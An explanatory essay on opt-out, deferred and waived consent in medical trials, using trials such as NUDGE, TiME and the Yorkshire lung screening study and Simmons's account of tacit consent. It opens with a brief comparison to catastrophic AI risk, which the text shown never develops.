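# Opt-Out and Deferred Consent in Large Trials, and Whether Anyone Can Opt Out of Catastrophic AI Risk

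## What do opt-out and deferred consent replace?

Opt-out enrolment and deferred consent replace prior informed consent in medical trials. This is the agreement a person gives before enrolment, once investigators have told them about the study, they understand it and they are free to refuse. In an opt-out trial, investigators tell people about the study beforehand and enrol everyone who does not object. In a deferred-consent trial, they enrol patients first, usually because treatment cannot wait, and later ask for consent to continue. The Nuremberg Code, a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, made prior informed consent "absolutely essential", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* it is now the core of bioethics.

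Opt-out and deferred consent also offer detailed answers to the more general problem of what to do when someone exposes people to a risk without asking them. Companies that build advanced AI may be exposing everyone alive to some risk of catastrophe, also without asking. It helps to look first at how trial participants can refuse, to judge whether people have any similar way to refuse the risk from AI.

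### Random allocation and equipoise

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets. With enough patients, this makes the groups similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, measured or not, so investigators can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. An explanatory trial tests what a treatment, often a new drug, does under ideal conditions. A pragmatic trial runs within ordinary care, with few exclusions and little extra work for patients, to help people choose between treatments. Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, describe the two as ends of a continuum, with most real trials somewhere between. A registry trial, in which investigators find patients or collect outcomes through an existing patient register, is usually near the pragmatic end.

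Many pragmatic trials compare two treatments that doctors already use every day. A patient outside the trial would have got one or the other, so enrolment seems to add little or nothing to her risk. But it removes a decision that she or her doctor would otherwise have made.

The usual justification for leaving that decision to chance is equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which of the compared treatments is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, distinguished two versions of it. Theoretical equipoise holds only while the evidence for treatments A and B balances exactly. A slight new finding or even a hunch upsets it, so hardly any trial could start on that condition, let alone finish. Clinical equipoise holds as long as experts honestly disagree, provided the trial's design makes it reasonable to expect that the results will settle the matter.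 An investigator may then firmly prefer B, so long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer A. In a *BMJ* debate, *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Hey, London and colleagues (2017) argued that every arm of such a trial is broadly consistent with competent care, so patients need not fear being disadvantaged by enrolling. Their opponents, Annette Rid and Franklin Miller, thought it a mistake to hold research to the norms of clinical practice at all.

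Equipoise does not replace consent, because it concerns only experts' judgment. Two treatments that experts rate equally may differ in a side effect that matters a great deal to one patient. A patient's consent also does not make up for a lack of equipoise. Freedman rejected the idea that a patient's agreement could entitle a doctor to offer her a treatment the doctor considers inferior.

### The parts of prior informed consent

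Prior informed consent has four working parts (information, understanding, voluntariness and an authorising act) and one precondition, that the person is able to decide.

Information means that investigators tell a participant about the study's purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives, and that she may leave the study. This protects her from deceit and lets her and others hold the investigators to what they said. Such accountability is a reason to disclose risks fully, even when a long form is harder to follow.

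Understanding makes a participant's choice her own, but it is often the weakest part of consent in practice. Many participants overestimate what a trial will do for them and play down its risks, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. *Piloting an ICU follow-up clinic* reports that most of the patients and relatives interviewed after an ordinary consent conversation were satisfied with it, yet very few could recall hearing about randomisation. Some may have understood it at the time and forgotten it after intensive care. Even so, the fair comparison for any alternative method is consent as it actually happens.

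The requirement that consent be voluntary protects a patient from pressure. Philosophers usually define coercion as a serious threat to leave someone much worse off, if she refuses, than she is now or ought to be. Medical ethics is stricter. If a patient has good reason to fear that her care will suffer if she declines her own doctor's study, her consent does not count, even if the doctor never threatened anything. The right to withdraw extends this protection beyond enrolment.

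A participant authorises research by signing a form or saying yes, and this act protects her authority over what others do to her. In *TwiC or treat?*, Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017) argue on Kantian grounds that research exposes some people to risk for the benefit of others, and respects them only if they know the study's aim and adopt it as their own. They borrow a distinction from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp between autonomous authorisation, which meets that standard, and effective consent, which merely satisfies the rules. A signed form can be effective consent without being autonomous authorisation.

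Valid consent needs all of these parts, but a refusal needs far less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's refusal of an intervention in their own body often binds doctors even when the patient is badly informed or not fully able to decide. Investigators might therefore stop requiring consent and still respect refusals, and the case for opt-out enrolment depends heavily on that possibility.

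### From a signature to no question at all

Written opt-in requires the most from participants, who must read an information sheet, discuss it and sign before they can be enrolled. In a lighter variant, targeted consent, the explanation is spoken but participants still sign. Short verbal opt-in requires no signature. In one version of it, integrated consent, the treating doctor raises the trial during an ordinary consultation, the patient agrees aloud, and the doctor notes the agreement in the patient's record.

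In an opt-out after a conversation, someone explains the trial to the patient in person and tells her she will be enrolled unless she objects. She has the chance to ask questions, and the investigator knows she heard the explanation.

An opt-out after general notice takes away that assurance. General notice is information given to everyone at once, by poster, banner, letter or website, so investigators cannot tell whether a silent person agreed, did not mind or never looked. *Mechanisms for Notification*, by O'Rourke and Spector-Bagdady, describes the example of STOP CRC, an American trial meant to raise rates of bowel-cancer screening. Investigators wrote to people aged 50 to 74 who were overdue for screening, gave a telephone number for anyone who did not want a test by post, and sent a kit to everyone else. Such a trial also needs to track who objects so that investigators do not collect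 their data. A poster that gives people no way to object does not provide an opt-out.

Under deferred consent, the patient or her family can refuse only the parts of the trial that haven't happened yet. Peddle, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, distinguish it from a similar model that they use in SWiFT Canada, a trial of whole blood for badly bleeding trauma patients. In SWiFT Canada, crews enrol patients without asking, and investigators tell them afterwards, by bracelet and by letter, how to withdraw. Patients who don't respond stay in the trial, whereas deferred consent requires someone to go back and ask for their consent.

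The last arrangement is a waiver of consent, in which an ethics committee permits a study to run without asking participants at any point. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences set three conditions: the research has important social value, it would not be feasible without the waiver, and it poses no more than minimal risk. The terms are used inconsistently. Watson, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research*, count opt-out trials as a kind of waiver because nobody has to say yes, and some ethicists have used "streamlined consent" to mean seeking no consent at all. Investigators can still tell participants about a study run under a waiver. O'Rourke, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, in *Notification*, report a recommendation that this should be the default unless it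 would change participants' behaviour and spoil the study.

### Randomising first and telling afterwards

Two designs depart from this order by assigning patients to a treatment at random before anyone discusses it with them. Marvin Zelen proposed one of them in 1979, and *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) describes its two forms. The single-consent form compares a new treatment with usual care, and investigators approach only the patients assigned to the new treatment. The rest continue with usual care and generally never learn that they are in a trial. The double-consent form compares two active treatments, and investigators tell all participants about their assigned treatment, which they may decline.

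Zelen's reasons were partly psychological. Doctors may be reluctant to admit to a patient that they do not know which treatment is better, and patients who hear of a new treatment and then fail to get it are disappointed, which can distort the results. The drawback is that refusals dilute any real difference between the treatments, because investigators must analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who declined. The Yorkshire Lung Screening Study randomised 89,917 people in this way. Watson and colleagues report that only those in the invited group who came to a lung check got a full explanation of the research.

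In the other design, trials within cohorts, patients with a given disease first join a long-running study that follows their health. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* (Kessels, May and colleagues, 2023) describes a consent process in stages. On joining, patients agree to data collection and to random selection for future trials, knowing that they will not be told if they are placed in a control group. When there is a new treatment to test, investigators randomly select some of the eligible members and ask them for full consent to it. The other eligible members continue with standard care and serve as the comparison.

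An earlier version left out the agreement to future randomisation. Weijer and colleagues called that version unethical and wrote that aspects of the design "seem like a trick to increase RCT enrollment" (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). They argued that a waiver of consent could not justify it, because a waiver requires that the research be infeasible otherwise, and investigators can always ask for the general agreement at entry. They prefer the staged version but deny that it amounts to full consent, because people cannot adopt the aim of a study they have not heard of. In RECTAL BOOST, a Dutch trial of extra radiation for rectal cancer, investigators randomised patients directly after they joined the cohort, so the investigators already knew which trial the agreement to "future" randomisation would serve. However, Kessels and colleagues report that patients in cancer trials of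 this type had no ethical objection to serving as controls without further notice.

### One patient, three versions of one trial

Suppose Anna, who is 70, arrives at an emergency department at nine in the evening with a severe infection. She is drowsy but can talk, and she needs fluid through a drip. A hypothetical trial compares two salt solutions, both in daily use, at three hospitals that each use a different consent method.

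| | Opt-in | Opt-out after general notice | Deferred consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she is told | 21:10, by a researcher at the bedside | On arrival, if she reads the banner by the door or the leaflet in her papers | Day 3, by a researcher on the ward |
| When chance picks her fluid | 21:40, after she signs | 21:15 | 21:15 |
| When she could first refuse | 21:10, before anything has happened | From the moment she notices the notice, perhaps five minutes before the drip | Day 3 |
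| What refusal would stop | Random allocation, trial fluid and data collection | The same, if she objects before 21:15; after that, the remaining bags and further data collection | Further data collection, and any bags still to come |

Anna could receive the same fluid in all three hospitals. In the first, she waits half an hour for it, or her doctors start a fluid of their own choosing and the trial misses the most important hours. She is also feverish and half asleep when she signs at 21:40, so she may not fully understand what she is agreeing to. In the second, she can refuse, as in the first, but only if she sees a banner while she is ill. In the third, she hears the explanation with a clear head, but by then the drip has probably been taken down and refusing can affect little besides the use of her records. Investigators differ in what they do with data they already hold. In SWiFT Canada,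 they keep a minimum set.

### Why investigators want alternatives, and why critics resist

The plainest reason to replace prior consent is the time it takes. Peddle and colleagues cite a hospital study of massively bleeding patients in which each minute's delay to transfusion was associated with 5% higher odds of death. This does not establish that delay caused the deaths, and consent is only one source of delay, but a proper consent conversation would take many minutes. Most of these patients cannot decide anyway, and a relative with legal authority is seldom at the roadside. Requiring prior consent without exceptions would exclude them from research, and their doctors would continue to treat them by guesswork.

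Outside emergencies, the case for replacing prior consent rests on its cost and on who ends up in the sample. Watson and colleagues estimate that in a very large screening trial only 5 to 15% of those approached might consent, and those who do are unlikely to resemble the rest. Low income, caring duties, inflexible jobs and trouble reading long forms keep people out. Sometimes asking for consent also ruins the experiment. Investigators who want to know whether a reminder letter brings people to screening cannot first talk to them about screening.

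Much of the disagreement is about what consent is for. Goldstein and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on the ethics of pragmatic trials and found that most writers treat consent as protection against the added risks of research. On that view, simplified consent or none is enough when the added risk is close to nil. Goldstein and colleagues object that research oversight also protects people's liberty, and a case from ordinary medicine supports them. Doctors must respect a capable Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion even though she may die, and protecting her from medical harm can't explain that duty. In defense of waivers, Faden and colleagues argue that patients share a common purpose in a health system that learns, and so have reason to give up some control over low-risk comparisons. This may well show that people ought to agree, but it is a weaker reason for not asking them.

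Both sides also appeal to the interests of disadvantaged patients. Watson and colleagues reviewed nine British trials that ran without prior consent, all of them attempts to raise cancer screening, mostly in deprived or under-served groups. They see dropping consent as a possible way to include those groups. The critic Neena Modi worries that patients with poor health literacy would lose most if investigators stopped explaining trials. Watson and colleagues acknowledge a related concern, that calling consent a "barrier" risks obscuring that it is a right. They found no reports of patients' views on waivers in non-emergency trials of this kind.

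*Patient Partner Perspectives Regarding Ethically and Clinically Important Aspects of Trial Design* reports that patients advising on dialysis trials wanted an individual choice, were open to shortened forms and opt-outs, and would accept a waiver only in narrow circumstances. Investigators had made little use of the options between full consent and a waiver when Zhang, Nicholls and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, surveyed 1,988 pragmatic trials published between 2014 and 2019. Consent was in place in 1,691 trials, and 139 went ahead without it. Only 14 reports mentioned a simple opt-out and two an integrated consent, though most of the trials had begun before ethicists published these proposals. Fewer than half of the trials that skipped consent for some or all of the study gave a reason. Those that did were as likely to cite the use of standard treatments,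 which international guidelines do not accept as a justification, as minimal risk.

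## How does opt-out enrolment work, and how many people refuse?

In opt-out enrolment, investigators search medical records for people who fit the trial, notify them, wait for objections and randomise everyone else. Reported refusal rates range from about one person in ten to about one in 700. Attitudes to research probably explain only part of this variation, because trials also differ in how investigators notified people, how much effort it took to object and what counted as an objection.

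### From a records search to random allocation

NUDGE, an American trial, tested whether text messages would help people with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes refill their prescriptions on time. *Leave me out* (Sandy, Glorioso and colleagues, 2021) describes how it enrolled patients. Investigators searched the electronic records of two health systems around Denver. Denver Health treats about a quarter of the city's residents, including many of its poorer ones, and the other system treats military veterans. Investigators mailed each of the 9,444 eligible patients a packet in English, Spanish or both, containing a letter signed by the lead investigator at the patient's own health system, a sheet of common questions, an opt-out form, an anonymous survey and a stamped envelope. Patients had four weeks to return the form. Investigators enrolled everyone whose form had not arrived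 by the printed deadline, and later removed anyone whose form arrived late.

The post office returned 398 packets as undeliverable. Investigators excluded those patients and did not count them as refusals, which seems the right rule, since a returned letter is good evidence that the patient had no chance to object. However, 396 of the 398 were patients of Denver Health, which serves poorer residents, so the rule removed about one in 20 patients from that system and almost nobody from the veterans' system.

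Investigators also use "opt-out" for a weaker arrangement. *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* describes an American stop-smoking trial that sent eligible patients either a letter with a stamped opt-out postcard or an email, and removed anyone who objected within two weeks from the recruitment list. Smokers who did nothing stayed on that list, whereas NUDGE enrolled patients who did nothing in the trial itself.

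NUDGE patients could object before anything happened to them. In a cluster trial, investigators randomise whole clinics or wards, usually before the patient arrives. TiME was a cluster trial in 266 American dialysis units. Some units adopted a default session of at least 4.25 hours for new patients, and the rest set no particular length. The American Society of Nephrology (2019) reported that the team enrolled 7,035 patients by opt-out, with no research staff in the units and using only data that the clinics already collected. A patient who objected would still have been treated in a unit that followed its assigned policy, although she and her doctor could choose a different session length.

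TiME enrolled patients quickly through opt-out. However, investigators stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 1.1 years because session lengths in the two groups differed too little, according to the NIH Collaboratory's *TiME Trial Confirms Feasibility of Embedding Large Pragmatic Trials in Clinical Care* (2019). They saw no reduction in deaths or hospital admissions. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* uses TiME to argue for consulting patients beforehand. Investigators who ask for consent learn from low take-up, and from the conversations themselves, when patients dislike some feature of a trial. Without that step, they may find out only once the trial is running. Opt-out restores some of this feedback if objecting is easy enough for the refusal rate to reflect patients' objections.

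### What happens to data after an objection

Trials differ most in how they handle late objections. RESPROTECT tests ultraviolet lamps against respiratory infections in French nursing homes. Under its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, residents or their representatives may object at any time until investigators analyse the results, and investigators then permanently delete all the data they have collected on that resident. The lamps stay on, so residents who object still breathe the treated air.

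*Impact Assessment of the Allergy Fact Checker* describes a hospital study of software that helps doctors remove doubtful antibiotic-allergy labels. Investigators notify patients through posters, a web page and a letter in the patient's records app. The study has a stricter limit on removing data, because investigators remove an objector's earlier data only if they have not yet locked the dataset against changes.

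Deleting the data of people who opt out respects their objection most fully, but it can distort the result. Suppose some patients leave a trial because its daily text messages irritate them, while the control group receives no messages. Deleting the leavers' data removes impatient people from one group only, so the two groups no longer match. Investigators can avoid this by closing the objection window before randomisation, when nobody knows which group they will be in, but cluster trials often cannot offer such a window.

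### Registry trials and intensive care

A registry trial can be quick and cheap without opt-out enrolment. TASTE, run mainly in Sweden between 2010 and 2013, tested whether doctors treating a heart attack should suck the clot out of the blocked artery before widening it. Doctors randomised 7,244 patients through the national register of coronary procedures, which already held most of the information the trial needed. Patients had to opt in by agreeing aloud before randomisation and confirming in writing within 24 hours, though people facing an emergency heart procedure may not take in much of what they are told. About 3% of patients in each group died within 30 days.

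In intensive care, many patients are too ill or too heavily sedated to object, and investigators who compare whole units have sometimes not asked anyone for consent. O'Rourke and Spector-Bagdady describe REDUCE MRSA, which compared three ways of preventing infection with a drug-resistant bacterium in the adult intensive-care units of one American health system. The ethics board waived consent but required a notice in every room. By contrast, staff in neoGASTRIC, a feeding trial in newborn units, told parents about the study in person and let them opt out, according to *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care*.

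*WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* (Larsson, Valadkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Swedish trial that plans to reduce routine blood tests and chest X-rays in units that handle about 53% of the country's adult intensive-care admissions. Each unit switches to the reduced routine on a randomly chosen date, and outcomes come from a national register. The protocol has no consent procedure for individual patients, on the grounds that the trial uses register data and improves the quality of care. Doctors may still order any test a patient needs.

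The main outcome is death within 30 days. Investigators will consider the new routine safe enough if they can rule out a rise of three percentage points from a baseline of 18%. Larsson and colleagues calculate that a rise of that size would mean about 670 more deaths across the projected 22,428 admissions. They think this is implausible, since earlier studies of reduced testing showed no sign of higher mortality, and they check deaths every month. They also point out that Swedish units were already adopting the routine outside a trial. These are good reasons to run the study but weaker reasons for leaving patients uninformed, since giving each patient or family a leaflet would not have spoiled a result drawn from a death register.

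### Why refusal rates differ so much

Of the 9,046 NUDGE patients whose packets were not returned to sender, 906 (10.0%) sent back the opt-out form. They were older than the patients who stayed in and more likely to be white, non-Hispanic and male. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients over 80 were about five times as likely to opt out as those 50 or younger. Black patients were about a third less likely to opt out than white patients, and Hispanic patients were more than 40% less likely.

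Sandy and colleagues welcome this pattern because trials usually have too few patients from minority groups. But they acknowledge that they could not check whether patients had received or read the packet. A low refusal rate among Hispanic patients could therefore mean that they were more willing to take part, or that fewer of them opened an envelope from a research team.

About half of those who opted out also returned the survey. Almost 47% of these respondents feared that the study would take too much time, 20% said they already took their medicine on time, and 19% were uncomfortable with the technology. Only 6.9% distrusted the researchers. The most common reason looks like a misunderstanding, since the study mostly involved receiving text messages. Investigators rightly honoured those refusals anyway, because people are entitled to decline a study even for a mistaken reason.

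The two health systems sent the same kind of packet, but 20.2% of veterans opted out, compared with 7.5% of patients at Denver Health. The population therefore matters as well as the procedure. Both rates are higher than in the two earlier studies that Sandy and colleagues cite for comparison. In a mailed bowel-screening study, 2.5% opted out within three weeks, and in a texting campaign against smoking, about 1% did so within two. A longer window may have raised the NUDGE rates. The form and stamped envelope probably did too, because they made refusing easy.

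The Yorkshire lung screening trial is at the other extreme. In *Participation in community-based lung cancer screening*, Crosbie, Gabe and colleagues report extracting data on 89,917 people from general practices in Leeds and excluding 123 of them (0.14%) who had registered dissent with the study or used the NHS's national data opt-out, a standing instruction that keeps a patient's confidential records out of research and planning. The trial's design makes it doubtful that this figure shows near-universal acceptance.

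*Yorkshire Lung Screening Trial (YLST)*, the protocol by Crosbie, Gabe and colleagues (2020), relied on posters in doctors' surgeries, displayed before each extraction of data, to tell patients about the trial. Investigators took lists of current and former smokers aged 55 to 80 from 84 of the city's 86 practices and randomised households, about half to an invitation and half to no contact. The posters were the only notice for the control group, so anyone in it who did not visit the surgery or read the posters would not have known there was anything to object to. Part of the recruitment also took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when fewer people visited surgeries in person.

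The invited group received letters, but these presented the lung check as a routine NHS service and did not mention research. Investigators left the research out deliberately, to learn how people would respond to a real screening programme, and ethics reviewers approved the omission. Of the 44,943 people invited, 22,128 never telephoned. Investigators classed them as non-responders and used their records. Perhaps most of them were declining a scan and would not have minded the research, but they could not have learned from the letter that there was research to refuse.

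The count of 123 may also be too low. The protocol told investigators to remove, before randomisation, people with certain registered objections to sharing their general-practice records. If they did, the count omits some of the earliest objectors. Even after hearing a full explanation, few people backed out. *Uptake and 4-week quit rates from an opt-out co-located smoking cessation service* reports that 17 of the 6,819 people who attended a check declined a scan after discussion. But those people had telephoned, qualified and travelled to a mobile unit because they wanted their lungs checked, so their refusal rate is weak evidence about the other 83,000.

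### What the UK register shows

The Yorkshire figure is the only published refusal rate among the nine British screening trials that Watson and colleagues reviewed. They found the nine by screening 180 applications on the Confidentiality Advisory Group's register, which lists studies with legal permission to take identifiable patient data outside the care team without consent. Eight of the trials used a waiver and one sought consent after randomisation. Four had published their main results, and none reported what patients thought of the arrangement.

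The trials reached people whom research often misses. A third of the 14,466 people in a trial of ways to encourage cervical screening lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods. In a trial of text reminders for bowel screening, 21% of the 8,269 people enrolled came from that fifth, about what an unselected sample would give. Neither trial had data on ethnicity, so the investigators could not check whether enrolment was also inclusive in that respect. Watson and colleagues take the Yorkshire rate to suggest that most patients support opt-out or at least do not actively oppose it, but they add that patients may not have understood the process or been able to use it. That caveat deserves more weight than their suggestion, given how the notice reached people.

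The register also leaves out some trials, so nine is a minimum. It covers only studies that needed identifiable data from outside the care team, so it would not include a waiver trial that a hospital ran entirely on its own records.

### Does opt-out bring more people in?

Reviewers usually estimate that opt-out raises recruitment by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 35), based on a single trial. Parker, Mongelli and colleagues (2026) updated the Cochrane review behind that estimate in *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*. They included 91 studies, but the estimate for opt-out did not change, and they still rate its certainty as low.

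According to Trial Forge's *Opt-out rather than opt-in consent*, that trial tested a decision aid for bowel-cancer screening among Australians aged 50 to 74. Investigators recruited 66.6% of the 60 people allocated to opt-out and 46.7% of the 92 allocated to opt-in. The groups are uneven because a change in Australian law during the study forced the investigators to switch to opt-in to keep their ethics approval. The trial suggests that opt-out increases recruitment, but it had only 152 people and changed procedure partway through, so it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of the increase.

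Two recent American experiments give only weak evidence that opt-out framing raises enrolment. In *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment*, Shah, Coratti and colleagues (2025) emailed 5,176 patients with narrowed leg arteries about an exercise trial. Of those who got an ordinary invitation, 1.0% enrolled, compared with 3.6% of those whose email presented the trial as part of standard care and promised a call unless they declined. But only the second group received telephone calls, which may explain the difference. In *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients*, a study of home blood-pressure monitoring, Mehta, Teel and colleagues (2025) telephoned both groups and sent the opt-out group a monitor in advance. In the opt-out group 37.5% agreed, compared with 33.9% in the opt-in group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

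Together, the two results suggest that much of the effect in the first experiment came from the telephone calls. Parker and colleagues found with high certainty that telephone reminders add about six percentage points to recruitment where few people respond to a first letter, and that redesigned and tested information leaflets made almost no difference across 27,805 people. A better leaflet may still help people understand a trial, but it probably won't increase recruitment much.

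In both American experiments patients still had to say yes, so neither tested opt-out enrolment. When people are enrolled unless they refuse, the gain in enrolment is large almost by definition. Sandy and colleagues compared the mailed bowel-screening study, in which 2.5% opted out and 97.5% were therefore enrolled, with an opt-in rate of 23.1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from people who did not respond, so the size of the gain depends mainly on how many people leave such letters unanswered.

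### A thousand eligible patients

Suppose investigators identify 1,000 eligible patients for a low-risk trial, and 150 of them would refuse if someone sat down and explained the trial to them. The figure of 150 is invented, because nobody measured it in any of these trials. The opt-in rate comes from the bowel-screening study, the mailed-form rate from NUDGE, and the rate for posters with a register of objections from Yorkshire.

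| | Written opt-in | Mailed opt-out form | Posters and registered dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters returned undelivered | none assumed | 42 | no letters |
| Recorded objections | not needed | 96 | 1 |
| Enrolled | 231 | 862 | 999 |
| Enrolled, but would have refused | 0 | 48 | 149 |
| Willing, but left out | 619 | 36 | 0 |

Opt-in leaves out 619 willing people. Posters enrol everyone who is willing, but also almost everyone who is not. The mailed form does reasonably well on both counts, but requires a stamped envelope for each patient. If only 96 of the 958 patients who got the letter were unwilling, the form would have identified them all. If 300 were unwilling, it would have missed more than 200. Investigators know that 96 patients objected, but not how many should have, because they don't know what the silent patients had read and understood.

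The Australian estimate is imprecise. If 300 of the same thousand patients would have joined under opt-in, opt-out should bring in about 490, but the interval runs from 330 to 650. Investigators who planned a trial around 490 could easily miss their target.

### What the rules allow

American federal rules have no separate category for opt-out trials. An ethics board approves such a trial by waiving or altering consent under the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people. The board must find that the research poses no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and that investigators will inform participants afterwards where appropriate. It must also find that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable records, that it could not practicably be done without the identifying details.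 Since January 2024 the Food and Drug Administration has let boards apply the same test to trials of the drugs and devices it regulates. Neither rule requires investigators to let people opt out, so the NUDGE packet gave patients more than a waiver requires.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is hard to apply when a trial compares two standard treatments for a serious illness. In 2014 draft guidance, the federal Office for Human Research Protections counted the risks of standard treatments as research risks when a trial's purpose is to compare them and it exposes some patients to different risks from those they would otherwise face. On that view, many comparisons of standard treatments would fail the test, even if enrolment added little to a patient's risk.

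The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which covers only medicines, normally requires written consent before enrolment. Article 30 lets investigators treat a person as having consented if they informed her beforehand and she did not object, but only in a cluster trial within a single member state. The trial must also compare authorised medicines, used as their licences allow, with nothing added to standard treatment. Saline is a medicine, so an opt-out version of Anna's fluid trial would probably be unlawful there if a computer chose a fluid for each patient. It might be lawful if whole hospitals changed fluids in turn. The regulation also lets investigators keep data they collected before a participant withdrew. The RESPROTECT investigators, whom France allowed to use opt-out under its national law, went further than the regulation requires by promising to delete such data.

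Britain makes a similar distinction. Amended regulations for trials of medicines, in force since 28 April 2026, allow simplified consent in some low-risk cluster trials, but a trial that randomises capable adults individually to different medicines still needs their prior consent, so it cannot enrol them by poster. Trials of letters and reminders fall outside those regulations and can enrol tens of thousands of people that way. They need approval from a research ethics committee and, to use identifiable records without consent, support under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Yorkshire trial had both.

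Australia's National Statement, the ethics code for research there, sets conditions specifically for opt-out. The research must carry no more than low risk, and its public interest must substantially outweigh the interest in privacy. Near-complete participation must matter to the result and be unachievable if explicit consent is required. Investigators must also make reasonable attempts to inform everyone in plain language, allow people reasonable time to decline and give them a working way to do so. Posters on a surgery wall might not meet these last conditions. Other Australian law can still forbid opt-out, as the decision-aid trial's investigators discovered.

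The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, is stricter than any of these laws. Under its 2024 version, investigators must make sure that a capable adult has understood the study, then seek and document her freely given consent. The Declaration makes exceptions for people unable to consent and for research on stored data and tissue, but none for low-risk trials in capable adults. A Colorado ethics board approved NUDGE, in which 8,140 people became eligible for enrolment by not returning a form, but that procedure seems hard to reconcile with the Declaration's text.

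## When does silence count as agreement?

Some NUDGE patients never returned a form, and whether they agreed to anything depends on when doing nothing can count as agreeing. Political philosophers have argued about this for centuries. Few citizens have ever said they accept their government, so anyone who thinks a government needs its citizens' consent has to look for that consent in their silence.

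### The sleeping passenger and the silent board

In the late 17th century, John Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or even travels on its roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that, by this reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, though he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Hume thought a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages was little freer to leave his country, even if nobody was holding him there.

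The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agreed that Locke had stretched consent too far, but thought that people often do consent by silence. He defined consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, by expressing your intention to do so. A person must do this knowingly and voluntarily, but need not speak. In his example, a chairman announces at a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody says anything, so the members have consented, and they are as bound to turn up on Tuesday as if they had shouted "aye".

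Simmons set five conditions for reading silence in this way:

- It is clear that consent is at issue, and the person is awake and knows it.
- She has a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
- She knows when that period ends.
- The way to object is reasonable and fairly easy.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

If board members could object only by performing a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman had objectors imprisoned, their silence would not count as agreement. It would still count if they were merely nervous about speaking to him or worried that he might not drive them to the station afterwards. Hume's passenger meets almost none of the conditions for silence to count as agreement. He was asleep when he could have refused, and by the time he woke, refusing would have killed him.

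Simmons also separated acts that express consent from acts that only "imply" it. Someone's conduct may show that she would have agreed if asked, or it may bind her as though she had agreed, as when a person who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's decisions. In neither case has she consented. Much of the argument for opt-out trials concerns implied consent in this sense. Survey evidence that most patients would join a trial is evidence about what they would have said if asked. The claim that patients benefit from a health system that learns, and so owe it something in return, resembles the baseball case. Both may be good reasons to enrol people, but neither shows that those people consented.

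### Organ donation and the inertia objection

The most direct defence of opt-out as real consent comes from the debate about organ donation, where some countries take organs from anyone who did not register an objection while alive. Critics call this "presumed consent". Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, agrees with them that nobody can presume consent, because consent is something a person does, not an attitude that others may guess at. But he argues that not registering an objection can itself be the act, since no act is naturally an act of consent. The state may decide that staying off a register of objectors gives consent, just as it may decide that carrying a donor card does, so long as the rule is widely known.

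MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, rejects this argument. He accepts that people can consent implicitly but thinks they must also understand what they are doing, and he concludes that opt-out registers do not secure actual consent. He also rejects Michael Gill's fallback position that a policy can respect people's autonomy without their actual consent. MacKay does not conclude that governments should abandon opt-out, because other considerations, such as the lives that transplants save, may outweigh the lack of consent. Saunders (2016) replies in *Understanding (and) consent*. He denies that there is no consent at all without understanding. He also questions the claim that consent without understanding is invalid, though he treats it as more plausible.

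Even if Saunders is right about organs, his argument is weaker for trials. A national donation rule stays the same for years, covers everybody, and comes with public campaigns. Each patient hears of a trial's opt-out rule once, in a letter about a study she has never heard of. Simmons points out that an act can express consent only where there are shared conventions, and in medical research the familiar convention is that nobody is in a study until they sign something. An opt-out letter has to overturn that convention for each reader.

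The other main objection is that people stay with a default out of inertia, not because they have decided to. Johnson's *Defaults framing and privacy* reports participation of 20% when people had to opt in and 75% when they had to opt out, and attributes the gap separately to the wording of the question and to what happens to people who ignore it. According to the consumer researcher Mary Steffel, defaults work partly because people take the preset option for a recommendation, and partly because it lets them avoid a difficult choice. She also cites evidence that telling people about a default, and about what will happen if they do nothing, does not weaken its effect. So more patients might understand where they stand if the letter were clearer, but the number who reply might not change.

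Inertia does not always rule out consent. Imagine a patient who reads the letter, understands that she will be in the trial unless she objects, and leaves it on the kitchen table because she doesn't much mind. Simmons requires an intention to give permission, so her case is doubtful on his definition. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* explains that Raz, a legal philosopher, thought it enough that a person acts, or fails to act, in the belief that this will change what others are entitled to do. His example is a visitor who enters a park only for a pleasant walk, knowing that all visitors must keep its rules. By that standard the patient has consented. Her neighbour, who meant to refuse on Sunday and forgot, has not, or at least nobody would want to rely on it. A third patient, who took the letter for an advertisement and threw it away, has not consented either, but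 the investigator receives no form from any of the three and so cannot tell them apart.

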